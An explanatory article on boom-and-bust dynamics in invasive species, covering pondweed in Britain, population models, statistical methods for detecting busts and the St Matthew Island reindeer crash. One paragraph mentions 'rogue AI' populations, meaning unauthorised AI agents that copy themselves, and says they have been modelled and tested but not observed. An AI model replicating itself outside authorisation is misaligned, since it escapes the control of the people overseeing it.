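# Boom-and-bust dynamics and long-term decline of invasive populations

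## What a boom and bust is

In the study of biological invasions, a boom and bust is the rapid rise of an introduced species to outbreak numbers, followed by a large, rapid and lasting fall. People move plants, animals and microbes around the world, both by accident and on purpose. Most of these species fail in the new place, some settle and spread, and a few multiply until they choke rivers or strip forests. Some invaders have dwindled within a few decades of their peak, while others have stayed abundant for centuries.

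Canadian pondweed (*Elodea canadensis*), a trailing water plant from North America, is the standard example of an invasive species that dwindled. It was first reported in Europe at Waringstown, County Down, in 1836, according to its entry in the Flora of Northern Ireland. Only female plants grow in the British Isles, so the weed sets no seed there, but it spread well from broken pieces and buds alone.

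In *The Ecology of Invasions by Animals and Plants* (1958), the ecologist Charles Elton used the term "ecological explosion" for any enormous increase in the numbers of a living organism. One of his examples was pondweed, which he said was first seen in Britain in 1842, in a pond on the Scottish Border. It reached Leicestershire on American timber in the same decade, then spread down rivers, along canals and on birds to waters all over the country. At its peak, around the 1860s, fishermen on the Trent could not work their nets, barges on the Cam needed extra horses to pull them through the weed, and one or two bathers became entangled and drowned. It then declined "considerably and universally", though people had not brought it under control, and it never became a plague again. Elton could not explain the decline, and Simberloff and Ricciardi (2020) still call it a mystery in their *Foreword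 to Chapter Six* of the annotated edition.

Pondweed was the first invasive plant to attract much attention, and *Babingtonia pestifera* (Preston 2002) traces both its spread and its "intellectual reverberations". Elton's book did a lot to carry the idea into modern ecology. He would not have liked his story being read as nature putting itself right. As Simberloff and Ricciardi point out, he had already written in 1930 that the balance of nature "does not exist", because wild populations vary constantly and irregularly. When he wrote of a balance between populations, he meant only the shifting pressure of competitors, enemies and people that holds a species in check. He thought an explosion happened when a species escaped that pressure.

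### The basic terms

An invasive population is one whose species people moved outside its native range and that now reproduces and spreads there unaided, whether or not it does harm. *The impacts of biological invasions* (Haubrock, Everts and colleagues, 2025) argues for leaving harm out of the definition because "invasive" mainly describes a capacity to spread. The European Union's regulation instead defines invasive alien species by the threat or damage they bring to biodiversity. If a species has to do damage to count as invasive, one that stops doing damage no longer counts, and the claim that invaders become harmless with time is nearly true by definition.

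A boom is the rapid rise of an invasive population to outbreak numbers, and a bust is a large, rapid and sustained fall after a boom. There is no agreed figure for how large the fall must be. Simberloff and Gibbons, in *Now you See them, Now you don't!* (2004), considered only reported falls of at least 90 per cent in under thirty years. Strayer, D’Antonio and colleagues, in *Boom-bust dynamics in biological invasions* (2017), decline to set a general threshold, though they admit this leaves their definition "frustratingly vague". They reasonably point out that forest trees live and reproduce far more slowly than zooplankton, and that a fall of 20 per cent might matter a great deal in one lake and not at all in another. They instead ask researchers to set a threshold for each study before looking for a decline that meets it.

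Residence time is the time since a species arrived in a particular place. In 1862, pondweed had a recorded residence time of twenty-six years in Ireland, twenty in Britain, and perhaps a single summer in a ditch it had just reached.

### Why a boom need not end in a bust

The arithmetic behind all this is short. Let N be the number of individuals in a population. Let b be the rate of additions per individual, per year, and d the rate of losses per individual. In a single pond, additions include arrivals from outside as well as births, and losses include departures as well as deaths. Then the population changes at the rate

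dN/dt = N(b − d)

If the per-capita birth rate b and death rate d stay fixed and b is larger, the population grows exponentially. When b − d is 0.7 per year, the population roughly doubles every year and grows about a thousandfold in ten years.

No pond has room for that for long. As individuals crowd one another, b falls, or d rises, or both. The simplest assumption is that each changes in a straight line as N grows, so that b = b₀ − βN and d = d₀ + δN. Here b₀ and d₀ are the rates in a nearly empty pond, and β and δ measure how strongly crowding bites. Put these into the equation, write r for b₀ − d₀ and K for r/(β + δ), and the result is the logistic equation:

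dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

K is the carrying capacity, the population size the environment can sustain. While N is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. Growth is fastest at half of K. It stops at K, where b equals d. A graph of population size against time has the shape of a stretched S.

On the logistic curve, a population that starts below the carrying capacity, K, grows towards K and stays there. We should therefore ordinarily expect a successful invader to boom and then level off. Strayer and colleagues use the curve to represent a population that doesn't bust.

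For the population to fall after the boom, b has to drop below d. Additions have to fall or losses rise (or both) by more than crowding had already changed them when growth stopped. The environment might get worse, lowering K below the current population. Or the effect of crowding might be delayed, so that the population exceeds K before births and deaths respond, which ecologists call overshoot. Even a small gap between b and d can cause a large decline over time. A steady deficit of about 0.23 per individual per year removes 90 per cent of a population in ten years, and a deficit of 0.08 does so in thirty. For the low numbers to last, b and d then have to become equal again at a lower N. If they never do, the population goes extinct.

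Whether a population grows or shrinks depends on the difference between the two rates, so watching only one can mislead badly. Zebra mussels (*Dreissena polymorpha*) invaded the Hudson River in New York, and over the first twenty years their yearly mortality rose from 46 per cent to more than 99 per cent, partly because native blue crabs ate more of them. Yet Strayer and colleagues report that the number of mussels in the river did not fall, because enough young ones settled each year to replace the dead. A forecast based on d alone would have wrongly predicted a collapse.

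### Phases and patterns

Strayer and colleagues divide a boom and bust into four phases: pre-boom, boom, bust and post-bust. The pre-boom phase covers the time before the species arrives and sometimes a lag after it arrives, when its numbers stay low. Hawks cautions in *Why do some invasive species start to succeed only after a delay?* that some of these lags are only gaps in the record, because the species was already expanding where nobody had looked. In the post-bust phase, the population either persists well below its peak, though not necessarily at a constant level, or drops to zero.

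Pondweed in Britain fits this pattern reasonably well, with a boom from the 1840s to the 1860s, a bust over the following decades, and a post-bust phase that continues today. The plant survived the bust, and in the 1950s Elton found it in "moderate and permanent occupation of many waters". Wood, Maczey and colleagues (2024), in *Feasibility study for the biocontrol of Elodea nuttallii and E. canadensis*, describe it as still widespread and common across much of the United Kingdom, though a close relative, Nuttall's waterweed, has often replaced it.

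A boom and bust that happens once is called solitary. If the population rises and falls repeatedly, the pattern is recurring, and if the booms also come at more or less regular intervals, it is cyclic. Ecologists don't count the ordinary yearly cycle of summer growth and winter dieback. Recurring booms may or may not shrink each time. The distinction matters because a manager who mistakes a trough in a cycle for the end of an invasion will be unprepared for the next boom.

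The patterns look identical until enough time has passed, which was a problem for the naturalists who watched the pondweed decline. *Periodicity in Organic Life*, written for the Essex Field Club, declared that the weed's "period of prosperity is over", but also raised the possibility that the plant was periodic, like the thistles that overran Essex pastures in some years and not in others. If so, it would eventually become rampant again. That was a sensible guess at the time, and the British decline came to look like a single event only over the following century.

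### Numbers, range and impact

So far a boom has meant a rise in numbers. Studies of invasions also track range, which is the area a species occupies, and impact, which is the change it causes in native species or ecosystem processes. Numbers, range and impact often don't change together, and Strayer and colleagues warn against mixing them in one analysis.

Whether an invasion has gone bust can depend on whether one measures the population's size or its impact, as the Hudson mussels show. Strayer and colleagues compared mussel density with the mussels' effect on zooplankton, the tiny drifting animals of the open water, from 1993 to 2013. The effect boomed and went bust, but density did not follow the same pattern, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r² below 0.01). This is probably because the mussels' body sizes had shifted, so a count of mussels no longer measured the same thing.

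An invader's impact can also fail to track its numbers in other ways. If a sparse weed population already does most of the damage that a dense one would, even a large fall in numbers reduces the damage only slightly. Some effects appear years after the invader arrives, and some persist after it is gone.

A bust at individual sites may not show up in a species' recorded range. The GB Non-native Species Secretariat's *GB Non-native Organism Risk Assessment for Elodea canadensis* (D. Simpson and M. Duenas, 2011) describes how this pondweed typically invades a site, increases rapidly, declines steadily, and then either stabilises or disappears. It also gives records of the plant from 2,872 ten-kilometre squares of the national map. That total probably includes old records, in which case it cannot fall when the plant disappears from a site. Even a count of only the squares where the plant still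 grows could rise while many local populations declined, as the plant spread to new squares.

Suppose each lake the weed invades in a region holds 100 tonnes of it for five years and 10 tonnes from then on. The weed invades 10 lakes in the first five years, 20 more in the next five, and 40 more in the five after that. The regional total rises from 1,000 tonnes to 2,100 and then to 4,300, even though every lake invaded in an earlier period has lost 90% of its weed. If there are no lakes left to invade, five years later all 70 lakes hold 10 tonnes each, and the regional total has fallen to 700 tonnes.

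The British record roughly fits this pattern. Simpson and Duenas note that dramatic increases have been rare since the start of the twentieth century and have mostly come in new man-made waters such as drainage channels and gravel pits. This does not explain why the weed thins out at any one site. The record also suggests that "universally" was a little too strong. The Fishing Gazette's *The Story of a Canadian Water Pest* reports that in the summer of 1902, about forty years after the supposed national peak, pondweed had choked the shallows of Loch Leven in Scotland and anglers could hardly fish in many places. The bust is therefore only a rough description of Britain, and it does not describe New Zealand, where, as Simberloff and Ricciardi point out, the same species remains highly invasive and still displaces native plants.

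### How common is it?

Ecologists have disagreed for decades about how common boom-and-bust dynamics are. Mark Williamson, in his 1996 book *Biological Invasions*, gave several examples, mostly from islands, but called such dynamics "not common". Simberloff and Gibbons examined the reported cases in more detail and concluded that "spontaneous population crashes are a minor phenomenon in invasion biology", though they lamented how little reliable long-term data there was. Mark Davis, by contrast, wrote in 2009 that decline after a period of dominance was a "common dynamic", and Julie Lockwood and colleagues wrote in a 2013 textbook that "boom and bust dynamics may be quite common".

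This disagreement is partly about definitions. Simberloff and Gibbons were asking about spontaneous crashes of 90 per cent or more, and they suspected that competitors introduced later had caused several of the apparently spontaneous ones. Davis was writing about decline after dominance, which includes much smaller declines and any cause. Both could be right about the same species. But there is also a shortage of long records, and an ecologist's impression of what is common depends heavily on which invasive populations someone happened to keep counting.

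Whether invasive populations usually decline on their own matters outside ecology. Strayer and colleagues cite a Dutch survey in which an overwhelming majority of respondents believed that nature tends to return to its original state after an invasion, and similar claims often appear in popular books on invasive species. If that were generally true, leaving a new invader alone would be the least expensive way to deal with it.

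Whether it is true depends on several questions that the pondweed example doesn't answer. How can we distinguish a real bust from noise in the records, and what share of invaders go through one? What pushes b below d: exhausted resources, newly arrived enemies, native species that adapt, later invaders, or something nobody has identified? Why do some invaders never decline? Does the damage fade as the population falls, or does it persist, and when, if ever, is waiting a sensible policy?

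The N in the growth equation can count things that are not alive, so we can also ask whether a population of self-copying software would boom and then fade, as the pondweed did in Britain, or stay. Computer worms, which are programs that spread from machine to machine, and botnets, which are sets of compromised computers under common remote control, also gain and lose members, and their past outbreaks can be examined. A rogue AI population would be a set of AI agents running without authorisation and able to add further agents to itself. There are models and controlled tests of this, but no one has observed such a population sustaining itself.

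## How busts are detected and how often they happen

Ecologists usually measure a bust as the percentage fall from the highest count in the record to a low count some years later. When the counts are noisy, this method can produce a large apparent bust even if the population never declined.

### Measuring from the peak

Suppose an island has exactly 100 birds of an introduced species every year, but the yearly counts vary because observers miss some birds and count others twice. If the counts are normally distributed around 100 with a standard deviation of 30, the highest count over thirty years will typically be about 160 and the lowest about 40, each two standard deviations from the mean. Half the time the lowest count comes after the highest, and the population then seems to have fallen by 75 per cent.

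This happens because we picked those two years for their extreme counts. A record count is usually partly due to chance, so we should expect lower counts afterwards even if nothing has changed. Averaging reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If we compare the peak with the mean of the following ten years, the steady population still appears to fall from 160 to 100, or by 37.5 per cent. If we first replace each count with a three-year average, the standard deviation shrinks to about 17, but the drop from the highest average to the lowest is still around half.

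Scatter can also exaggerate real declines. If the island's population halves from 100 to 50 birds and the scatter stays at 30 per cent of the mean, a high of 160 before the decline and a low of 20 after it would be unremarkable. The true fall of 50 per cent would then appear as a fall of 87.5 per cent, just short of the 90 per cent threshold that Simberloff and Gibbons set.

To see how serious the problem is, Strayer and colleagues simulated populations whose true decline they knew. In their standard case, the population halved from year 10, the counts had a scatter of 30 per cent of the mean, and the record ran for thirty years after the peak. They then varied the depth of the bust, the scatter (from 10 to 100 per cent), the length of the record and the method of calculating the decline. Measuring the decline from the peak often produced apparent busts in populations that had grown logistically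 and then levelled off. It was accurate only when the counts varied little, the record was long and the real decline was severe. The team concludes that some published busts are probably exaggerated and others spurious.

A long record protects against error when it is used to estimate averages, but much less when it is used to find extremes. Even in a steady population, the longer counting continues, the further apart the highest and lowest counts lie. The same arithmetic as before gives an apparent fall of about 63 per cent with ten counts and 75 per cent with thirty.

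### Testing for a change of level

A better approach is to test for a lasting shift in the average count. The sequential t-test, which Rodionov developed to find abrupt changes in climate records, does this by dividing a series of counts into "regimes", stretches of years with different averages. Oro and Tirabassi (2026) applied a version of the test to waterbird counts and describe it in *Stochastic colonization, transient and boom–bust dynamics shape invasions by native taxa*.

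The analyst begins by choosing a cut-off length, l, which is roughly the shortest run of years that should count as a regime, and an acceptable rate of false alarms. The first l counts make up the first regime. The test then sets two thresholds, one above the regime's average and one below:

x* = x̄ ± t√(2σ²/l)

Here x̄ is the average of the current regime, σ is the typical standard deviation within any run of l years, and t comes from Student's t distribution with 2l − 2 degrees of freedom. Oro and Tirabassi used a cut-off of six years and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, which makes t about 3.17 if the test is two-sided. If a regime averages 100 nests and σ is 30, the thresholds are then about 155 and 45 nests.

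Suppose the next count is 40. It lies below 45, so a new and lower regime may have begun, and the test looks at the years that follow. It adds up the distances of the counts from the threshold, and the running total has to stay below zero for six years. Counts of 40, 48, 35, 30, 42 and 38 pass, because the total goes −5, −2, −12, −27, −30, −37. Had the second count been 60, the total would have risen to +10. The test would then have rejected the shift and put the 40 back into the old regime as one bad year. (The full formula also divides each total by lσ, which changes its size but not its sign.)

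Strayer and colleagues tried this test on their simulated populations, running a hundred trials for each scenario with a cut-off of ten years and a looser false-alarm rate of 10 per cent. The test typically found one shift around year 6, when growth gave way to a plateau, and another in year 14 or 15, although the bust had begun in year 10. Its main advantage over measuring from the peak is that it seldom found a bust in a population that had only levelled off. It missed more busts when they were mild, when the counts were noisy or when the record was short. Because it detects abrupt shifts, it is less useful when a population declines gradually.

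The delay of four or five years is hard to avoid because a test that requires a lasting decline can't be met until the decline has lasted. Strayer and colleagues suggest that field experiments might give earlier warning. For example, researchers could repeatedly fence predators out of small plots and compare the invader's survival inside and outside the fences. A widening gap would show that predation was rising, perhaps before the total count changed.

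With only a few counts, a simpler check is possible. Split a series of n counts into the last k and the n − k before them, and calculate

B = (early mean − late mean) / early mean

B is 0 if nothing has changed, 1 if the population has gone extinct, and negative if it has grown. The analyst then shuffles the years at random many times and recalculates B each time. If the real value is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, chance ordering is an unlikely explanation for the low counts at the end. However, starting the series at its highest count brings back the bias of measuring from the peak, because the early mean then includes a year picked for being high.

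One could also fit two curves to the counts, one logistic and one that includes a decline, and check whether the second fits better by enough to justify its extra parameters. Economists use a similar method to look for bubbles in property prices, but they typically have thousands of data points, whereas yearly counts of an invasive population since 1990 provide fewer than forty.

### Putting a probability on a collapse

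Zeros in animal counts are hard to interpret because observers may have missed animals that were present. If nobody sees a parakeet for five years and then somebody sees twelve, the birds were presumably there all along, or at least close by. In *Severe and rapid population declines in exotic birds*, Aagaard and Lockwood (2016) used a Bayesian method designed for such records. They define a collapse as a fall of at least 90 per cent within ten years that lasts at least three years.

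The data came from the Audubon Christmas Bird Counts, in which volunteers spend one day recording every bird they see or hear inside a circle fifteen miles across. The totals are divided by the hours that groups of volunteers spent searching, so that a year with more volunteers doesn't look like a year with more birds.

The model treats each year's count as a noisy measurement of the true abundance, which it estimates from a weighted sum of the counts from earlier years. It estimates the weights from the data, with almost no prior assumptions about them. The number of earlier years included depends on the longest run of zeros in the record. If that run is five years, the model uses the previous six, so that the sum always includes at least one positive count and a run of zeros is not treated as extinction.

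Aagaard and Lockwood ran the model for a billion iterations, each producing one history that the population might have had, given the counts. For each history they recorded the highest abundance and its year, the first year in which abundance was below a tenth of that peak, the abundance in that year, and the number of consecutive years the population then stayed below that level. These numbers give the severity of the collapse, how long it took and how long it lasted. The share of histories that contain a collapse is the probability that one happened.

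This rule still measures the fall from a maximum, so some bias remains, but it is strict enough to exclude most of the false cases that simpler methods produce. Aagaard and Lockwood measured from the lower end of the range of plausible peaks, and a steady population with 30 per cent scatter would almost never produce three years in a row below a tenth of its highest count. The rule is less reliable for scarce birds, whose counts are far noisier than that. The yellow-faced grassquit in Hawaii is listed as collapsed, but its estimated peak was only 0.06 birds per party-hour, or six birds in a hundred hours of searching, so the collapse was a change from a few sightings to none.

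### Sixty-eight populations of introduced birds

Aagaard and Lockwood began with 68 exotic bird populations in Hawaii, Puerto Rico, Los Angeles and Miami. The table shows that the share of these populations that went bust depends heavily on how strict the definition of a bust is.

| What counts as a bust | Populations | Share of the 68 |
|---|---|---|
| Any decline over a ten-year period | 44 | 65% |
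| A fall of at least 90 per cent at some point | 35 | 51% |
| The same fall in under ten years | 24 | 35% |
| The same, lasting at least three years (a collapse) | 16 | 24% |
| A collapse, with the population still low or gone when the record ended | 12 | 18% |

Not all of the 24 populations missing from the top row were thriving. The screening also removed populations that people hunted or controlled, that were not clearly self-sustaining, or that had records of less than ten years, so 16 out of 68 may understate the share that collapsed. However, one of the 16, the red-whiskered bulbul in Hawaii, had a probability of collapse of only about 15 per cent, while the others were all above 90 per cent, and it is unclear why it was included.

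The populations that collapsed lost nearly all their birds in an average of 3.8 years. They then stayed low for 7.1 years on average, with a range from 3 to 26. That average probably understates how long a collapse lasts, because six of the populations were still below the threshold when the record ended. Another six recovered somewhat and then declined again or died out. Four recovered and stayed above the threshold, and it is debatable whether those four had a bust in the ordinary sense of a lasting decline.

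It is hard to predict from these data which birds will collapse. Three of the parrots collapsed, but no pigeon or dove did. Fourteen of the 34 declining island populations collapsed, compared with two of the ten on the mainland, which would fit a suggestion by Strayer and colleagues that small, isolated places are especially prone to busts. In the statistical model, though, neither location nor taxonomic order explained much, and Aagaard and Lockwood suspect that they had too few of each to tell. Some species also collapsed in one place but not another. The chestnut mannikin collapsed in Puerto Rico but not in Hawaii, and the Indian silverbill did the reverse, while the orange-cheeked waxbill collapsed in both.

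Aagaard and Lockwood applied the same method to endemic Hawaiian birds and found that three of the twelve declining populations (25 per cent) had collapsed, compared with 36 per cent of the declining exotic populations in Hawaii. With so few native populations in the comparison, this difference does not clearly show that exotic birds are more prone to collapse than native ones.

### Native waterbirds in restored wetlands

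Oro and Tirabassi deliberately studied native birds, using data on 47 waterbird species that bred in 53 wetlands in eastern Spain between 1984 and 2023. Drainage, hunting and pollution had left these wetlands nearly empty of birds. After protection began in the late 1980s, bird numbers in each wetland grew from a low start, much as an invasive population grows at a new site. These populations were not invasive, because nobody had moved the birds and most were returning to places within their historical range. They are a useful comparison because, if native birds also boom and bust, a bust in an introduced species need not be related to its introduction.

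The record is unusually good because staff of the regional environmental authority visited almost daily through each breeding season and counted breeding pairs. It contains 640 series, one for each species in each wetland where it appeared. Oro and Tirabassi smoothed the counts with three-year averages, ran the sequential t-test, and sorted the results by the order of the regimes. They called a series a single boom-bust if the averages rose to one peak and then fell, and a multiple boom-bust if there were several peaks. They did this only for the 102 series with at least 1,000 breeding females in total over the forty years, because the test does not work for species that appear for a year and then disappear.

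Of the 102 series, 62 per cent showed a single boom and bust, 15 per cent showed more than one, 15 per cent rose throughout and 7 per cent declined throughout. By this count, 77 per cent of the populations went through at least one boom and bust, and only a minority followed the S-shaped growth described in textbooks.

But the rule behind the 77 per cent is very broad. It sets no minimum size for the fall, so a population with regimes of 100, 150 and 140 pairs would qualify if the test could distinguish them. It also classes a lot of ordinary fluctuation as boom and bust. Suppose a population starts near zero and then passes through three higher levels in random order. Only one of the six possible orders is a steady rise. The other five include a fall from a peak, so they would all count as one kind of boom-bust or the other.

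Oro and Tirabassi recognised this and also applied a stricter rule. The population had to start in a regime of fewer than 10 counts a year, reach a regime of more than 50 that lasted more than a year, and end at less than half the peak. Only 13 of the 102 series passed. Even this rule is lenient, since a fall of 51 per cent would satisfy it and most busts described in textbooks are more severe.

The test excluded 538 sparse series. In most of these, a few birds arrived, bred for a short time and disappeared, with an average stay of 4.3 years. If we count every species that ever bred in a wetland, broad boom-busts make up about 12 per cent of the series and strict ones 2 per cent. Excluding them is reasonable for studying populations that become large, since the sparse ones never did, but it would mislead readers about what usually happens after a species arrives, which in this case was failure.

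A local bust may also only mean that the birds have gone elsewhere. Oro and Tirabassi checked whether falls in one wetland matched rises in the others. The only clear case was the slender-billed gull, which alternated between two wetlands 20 kilometres apart. Counts from either wetland alone would have shown a bust while the gulls were breeding at the other. For the other species, they found no strong sign of such movement within the study area, though birds may have left it altogether.

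### The same species in different rivers

How often busts appear in European river records depends heavily on where one looks. In *Biological invasions are a population-level rather than a species-level phenomenon*, Haubrock, Soto and colleagues (2024) searched a database of 1,816 series of invertebrate counts from 22 countries and kept the introduced species recorded in at least five consecutive sampled years. That left 165 series and 20 species, and only 57 of the series had ten consecutive years.

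The New Zealand mud snail, the species with the most records, was becoming more abundant in France, Hungary and Luxembourg and less abundant in Denmark. It showed no significant trend in Germany, Spain or the United Kingdom. Trends could also differ between populations within one country. In France, about 85 per cent of the variation among trends in the killer shrimp, a predatory crustacean, reflected real differences between populations rather than chance. In Germany and Hungary, the figure was zero. A statement such as "the mud snail is declining" therefore doesn't hold across Europe, and a researcher with data from only one country could easily have published a false generalisation.

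Abundance and spread also followed different trends, as in the pondweed example. In Denmark, the mud snail was becoming less abundant where it already lived while it spread to new sites. The bladder snail did the same in Hungary.

Across all the species, 12 trends in abundance were significantly upward, 8 were significantly downward and 208 were not significant. These results don't show that busts are very rare, because Haubrock and colleagues used the Mann–Kendall test, which isn't designed to find them. The test compares each year with every later year, scores +1 when the later count is higher and −1 when it is lower, and adds up the scores. A population with counts of 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 gets a total of zero. A complete boom and bust can therefore give the same result as no trend, and so can a record too short to show one. The 208 non-significant trends do suggest that steep and continuing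 declines were uncommon during the years on record.

Results for zebra mussels are similar over a longer period. Haubrock, Soto and colleagues, in *Understanding the complex dynamics of zebra mussel invasions over several decades*, assembled 178 time series from nine European countries between 1972 and 2019. They found no significant trend in abundance for Europe as a whole, although the mussel was declining in France and perhaps increasing slightly in Hungary. However, the number of records in which it occurred rose steeply from 1973 to 1989, levelled off, and then fell significantly after 1998. Whether the zebra mussel appears to have passed its peak in Europe therefore depends on whether one measures abundance or occurrences.

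Pooling species can also hide busts. In 732 time series from rivers in Denmark, England, Hungary and parts of the Netherlands, Germany and Luxembourg, Haubrock, Carneiro and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing our understanding of biological invasions with long-term biomonitoring data*, found that the average share of introduced animals in the samples stayed constant over time. This doesn't rule out busts, because newly arrived species were still appearing in the samples, and their booms could have offset declines in earlier invaders. The records were also fairly short, averaging 11 years in Hungary and 24 in the Dutch, German and Luxembourg rivers.

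### Why the answers conflict

Much of the literature on busts consists of papers on single populations that someone thought had gone bust. Strayer and colleagues reviewed 56 such papers on introduced species. In 23 of them, the evidence for a boom and bust was a description without figures, and three gave no criterion. Of the 29 that reported the size of the decline, nine gave falls of 50 to 74 per cent, four 75 to 89 per cent, six 90 to 98 per cent, and ten more than 98 per cent. Nearly half of these 29 would therefore have failed Simberloff and Gibbons's 90 per cent test, even before correcting for the bias of measuring from the peak.

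A population can be described as having gone bust and still be abundant. *Contrasting Population and Life History Responses of a Young Morph-Pair* follows the vendace, a small plankton-eating fish, after it invaded Lake Vaggatem in northern Norway. The paper describes a boom, a bust, and then a post-invasion phase in which the vendace was abundant and still dominated the open water, where a native whitefish had been dominant before the invasion. "Bust" is a reasonable word for a fall from a very high peak, but a tally that counted this lake as a bust would mislead anyone who took the word to mean that the fish had nearly disappeared.

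Short records are another source of disagreement. Strayer and colleagues could find a study length for 54 of the papers in their review. Of these, 22 covered ten years or less, and half of those covered no more than five. Aagaard and Lockwood's rule allows a collapse to take up to ten years and requires it to last three more, so confirming one can take thirteen years of counts after the peak. With five years of data, a researcher can show that a population fell but not that it stayed down, and the fall might be one trough in a cycle. Simberloff and Gibbons suspected that several widely cited collapses were such troughs. They added that the distinction may not matter on a small island, because a population that would have recovered elsewhere may never recover there and may die out.

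Short records can lead researchers to overestimate or underestimate how often busts happen. If they start counting a species because it has become a nuisance, they start when its numbers are near a high and are then most likely to see a decline. A study that ends after ten years misses any later bust. Longer records would therefore not necessarily lower the estimates.

The choice of cases is a bigger problem than either of these. An ecologist who watches an introduced beetle hold steady for thirty years is unlikely to write a paper on boom-bust dynamics. Even a large collection of such papers therefore mostly leaves out the invaders that didn't go bust, and can't be used to estimate what share do. The 56 papers also covered regions, habitats and kinds of organism very unevenly. Simberloff and Gibbons had the same selection problem because they started from reported crashes. They usefully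 showed that several of these were doubtful, but they had no rate to support their verdict on how common such crashes are.

The two bird studies are better in this respect because they started from whole sets of populations and then looked for declines. Severe or well-marked busts occurred in 24 per cent of the introduced bird populations (those that collapsed) and 13 per cent of the native waterbird populations (those that passed the stricter rule). Declines of any sort from a peak occurred in 65 and 77 per cent respectively. The studies use different definitions, so their results agree less closely than they appear to. Still, these results explain much of the disagreement between Williamson and Davis.

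Roughly one in eight to one in four invaders that become established and numerous will probably go through a severe bust within a few decades, and well over half will probably drop noticeably below their peak at some point. This range comes from data on birds, some of them native, in a few warm places. No comparable figure exists for plants, insects or fish, and the true share for any of these groups could easily fall outside the range.

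## Overshoot and resource depletion

An invasive population can cause its own bust by growing past the carrying capacity before crowding has fully affected births and deaths, or by eating its food faster than the food grows back. Either way, the rate of additions per individual, b, can fall below the rate of losses, d, without any new enemy or competitor.

### When crowding acts late

In the logistic equation, growth slows according to how many individuals are alive at that moment. Real populations often respond later than that. A herd that overgrazes its range this summer may lose calves next spring, and the missing calves would not have bred for another year or two. The simplest way to include this is to make growth depend on the size of the population T years ago:

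dN/dt = rN(1 − N(t−T)/K)

The outcome depends on rT, the growth rate multiplied by the delay. If rT is below about 0.37, the population approaches the carrying capacity, K, smoothly. Between 0.37 and about 1.57, it overshoots K, then swings below and above it by smaller and smaller amounts until it settles. Above 1.57, the swings never die out.

These thresholds come from analysing small departures from K. If N = K(1 + x) and x is small, the equation becomes approximately dx/dt = −r·x(t−T). A departure can shrink steadily, in proportion to e^(−st/T), only if some s satisfies se^(−s) = rT. The left side never exceeds 1/e, or about 0.37, so if rT is larger than that, the population must oscillate around K. When rT is π/2, or about 1.57, x = cos(rt) is an exact solution of the approximate equation, so the swings stay the same size and each cycle takes 4T.

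Suppose ten animals arrive on an island that can sustain 1,000. They roughly double every year at first (r = 0.7), and crowding slows growth after a two-year delay, so rT is 1.4. In a numerical solution of the equation, the population reaches 1,000 in year 7. But its growth rate then depends on the population in year 5, which was only about 310, so it is still growing at a rate of 0.48 per year. It peaks at about 1,730 in year 9, falls to about 520 in year 13, and climbs back to about 1,450 about four and a half years later. With a six-month delay the population would not have overshot, and with a three-year delay it would have cycled indefinitely, with peaks dozens of times higher than the troughs.

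The population falls from 1,730 to 520, a loss of 70 per cent in four years, and a study that stopped in year 13 might well report a bust. Yet the population recovers because K has not changed. A delay alone therefore produces recurring booms, unless a trough is deep enough to cause extinction. Strayer and colleagues note that extinction becomes possible when growth is fast and the delay is long, and that a founding group with an unusual mix of ages adds to the risk.

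### Living off a stored stock

The delayed equation treats K as fixed, which is wrong for an invader whose food took decades to accumulate. A stock like that can feed far more animals for a few years than its yearly regrowth can feed permanently. Let F be the amount of food:

dF/dt = gF(1 − F/M) − aFN

dN/dt = N(eaF − m)

The food regrows at a rate g, up to a maximum M. Each consumer finds food at a rate that depends on a, the attack rate, and turns it into new consumers with efficiency e. Consumers die at the rate m. Their numbers rise while F is above m/(ea) and fall when it is below. The two equations balance when

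N = (g/a)(1 − m/(eaM))

The number of consumers that can live there in the long run is thus proportional to g, but the growth rate at the start of the invasion, eaM − m, doesn't depend on g. The speed of a boom therefore can't be used to predict how quickly the food will grow back.

Suppose the full stock of food could be converted into 10,000 animals, and the herd needs a fifth of that stock to maintain its numbers. Let the animals' death rate, m, be 0.2 per year and the food's regrowth rate, g, be only 0.02 per year. A small founding group then grows to a little under 5,000, far above the long-run balance of 160. The herd would probably never reach that balance. By the end of the boom it has eaten about 99 per cent of the food, which needs well over a century to recover to the level that can maintain the herd, and the last animals die within about fifty years. The herd can settle at a lower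 plateau only if some animals survive the shortage, perhaps by eating a second kind of food. If g were 1, the balance would be 8,000 and the population would approach it in shrinking swings.

Native species can also go through these dynamics. *Modeling herbivore functional responses causing boom‐bust dynamics following predator removal* (Haller‐Bull and Bode, 2021) applies a similar model to native herbivores. Haller‐Bull and Bode simulated a thousand communities of plants, herbivores and an invasive predator, then removed predators at various intensities. They warn that removing predators too quickly may cause the herbivore that managers want to protect to boom and then crash below its original numbers.

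### The reindeer of St Matthew Island

St Matthew is a treeless island of 128 square miles in the Bering Sea. In August 1944 the US Coast Guard released 24 female and 5 male reindeer there, all yearlings, as reserve food for the staff of a small radio station. The station closed soon afterwards. The island had no wolves, and its low ground was covered in a thick mat of lichen, the reindeer's main winter food. The biologist David Klein visited in 1957, 1963 and 1966 and described the herd's history in *The Introduction, Increase, and Crash of Reindeer on St. Matthew Island* (1968). Lee (2023) reprints the paper in full in *Note to File*.

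By 1957 there were about 1,350 reindeer. The Alaska Game Commission's *Caribou Management studies* (1958) reported that the herd had grown by an average of 34 per cent a year since 1944 and was in excellent condition. Females weighed 24 to 53 per cent more than those in domestic herds, and males 46 to 61 per cent more. By the summer of 1963 the herd had reached 6,000, or 47 per square mile, when the usual advice for safe grazing was no more than 18. Adult females weighed 38 per cent less than in 1957 and adult males 43 per cent less, about the same as domestic reindeer.

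The lichen was in much worse condition. On neighbouring Hall Island, which had no reindeer, the mat was 8 to 12 centimetres deep. On St Matthew's old winter range in 1963, it was seldom deeper than one centimetre and consisted mostly of loose, broken pieces. The reindeer had eaten and trampled the lichen, and the wind had carried off fragments. Grasses and sedges were spreading into the gaps.

When Klein returned in 1966, he found 42 live reindeer and many skeletons. Nobody had been on the island during the crash, so he had to date it from the remains. Moss was already growing on the bones. The youngest animal he shot was just over four years old, so no calf from 1963 or later seemed to have survived. Unborn calves among the skeletons were the size expected in late February and March. Marrow fat normally persists for five years or more after death, but the leg bones contained none, which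 pointed to starvation. He concluded that nearly the whole herd had starved in the late winter of 1963–64, when weather stations on two other Bering Sea islands recorded their deepest snow in twenty years.

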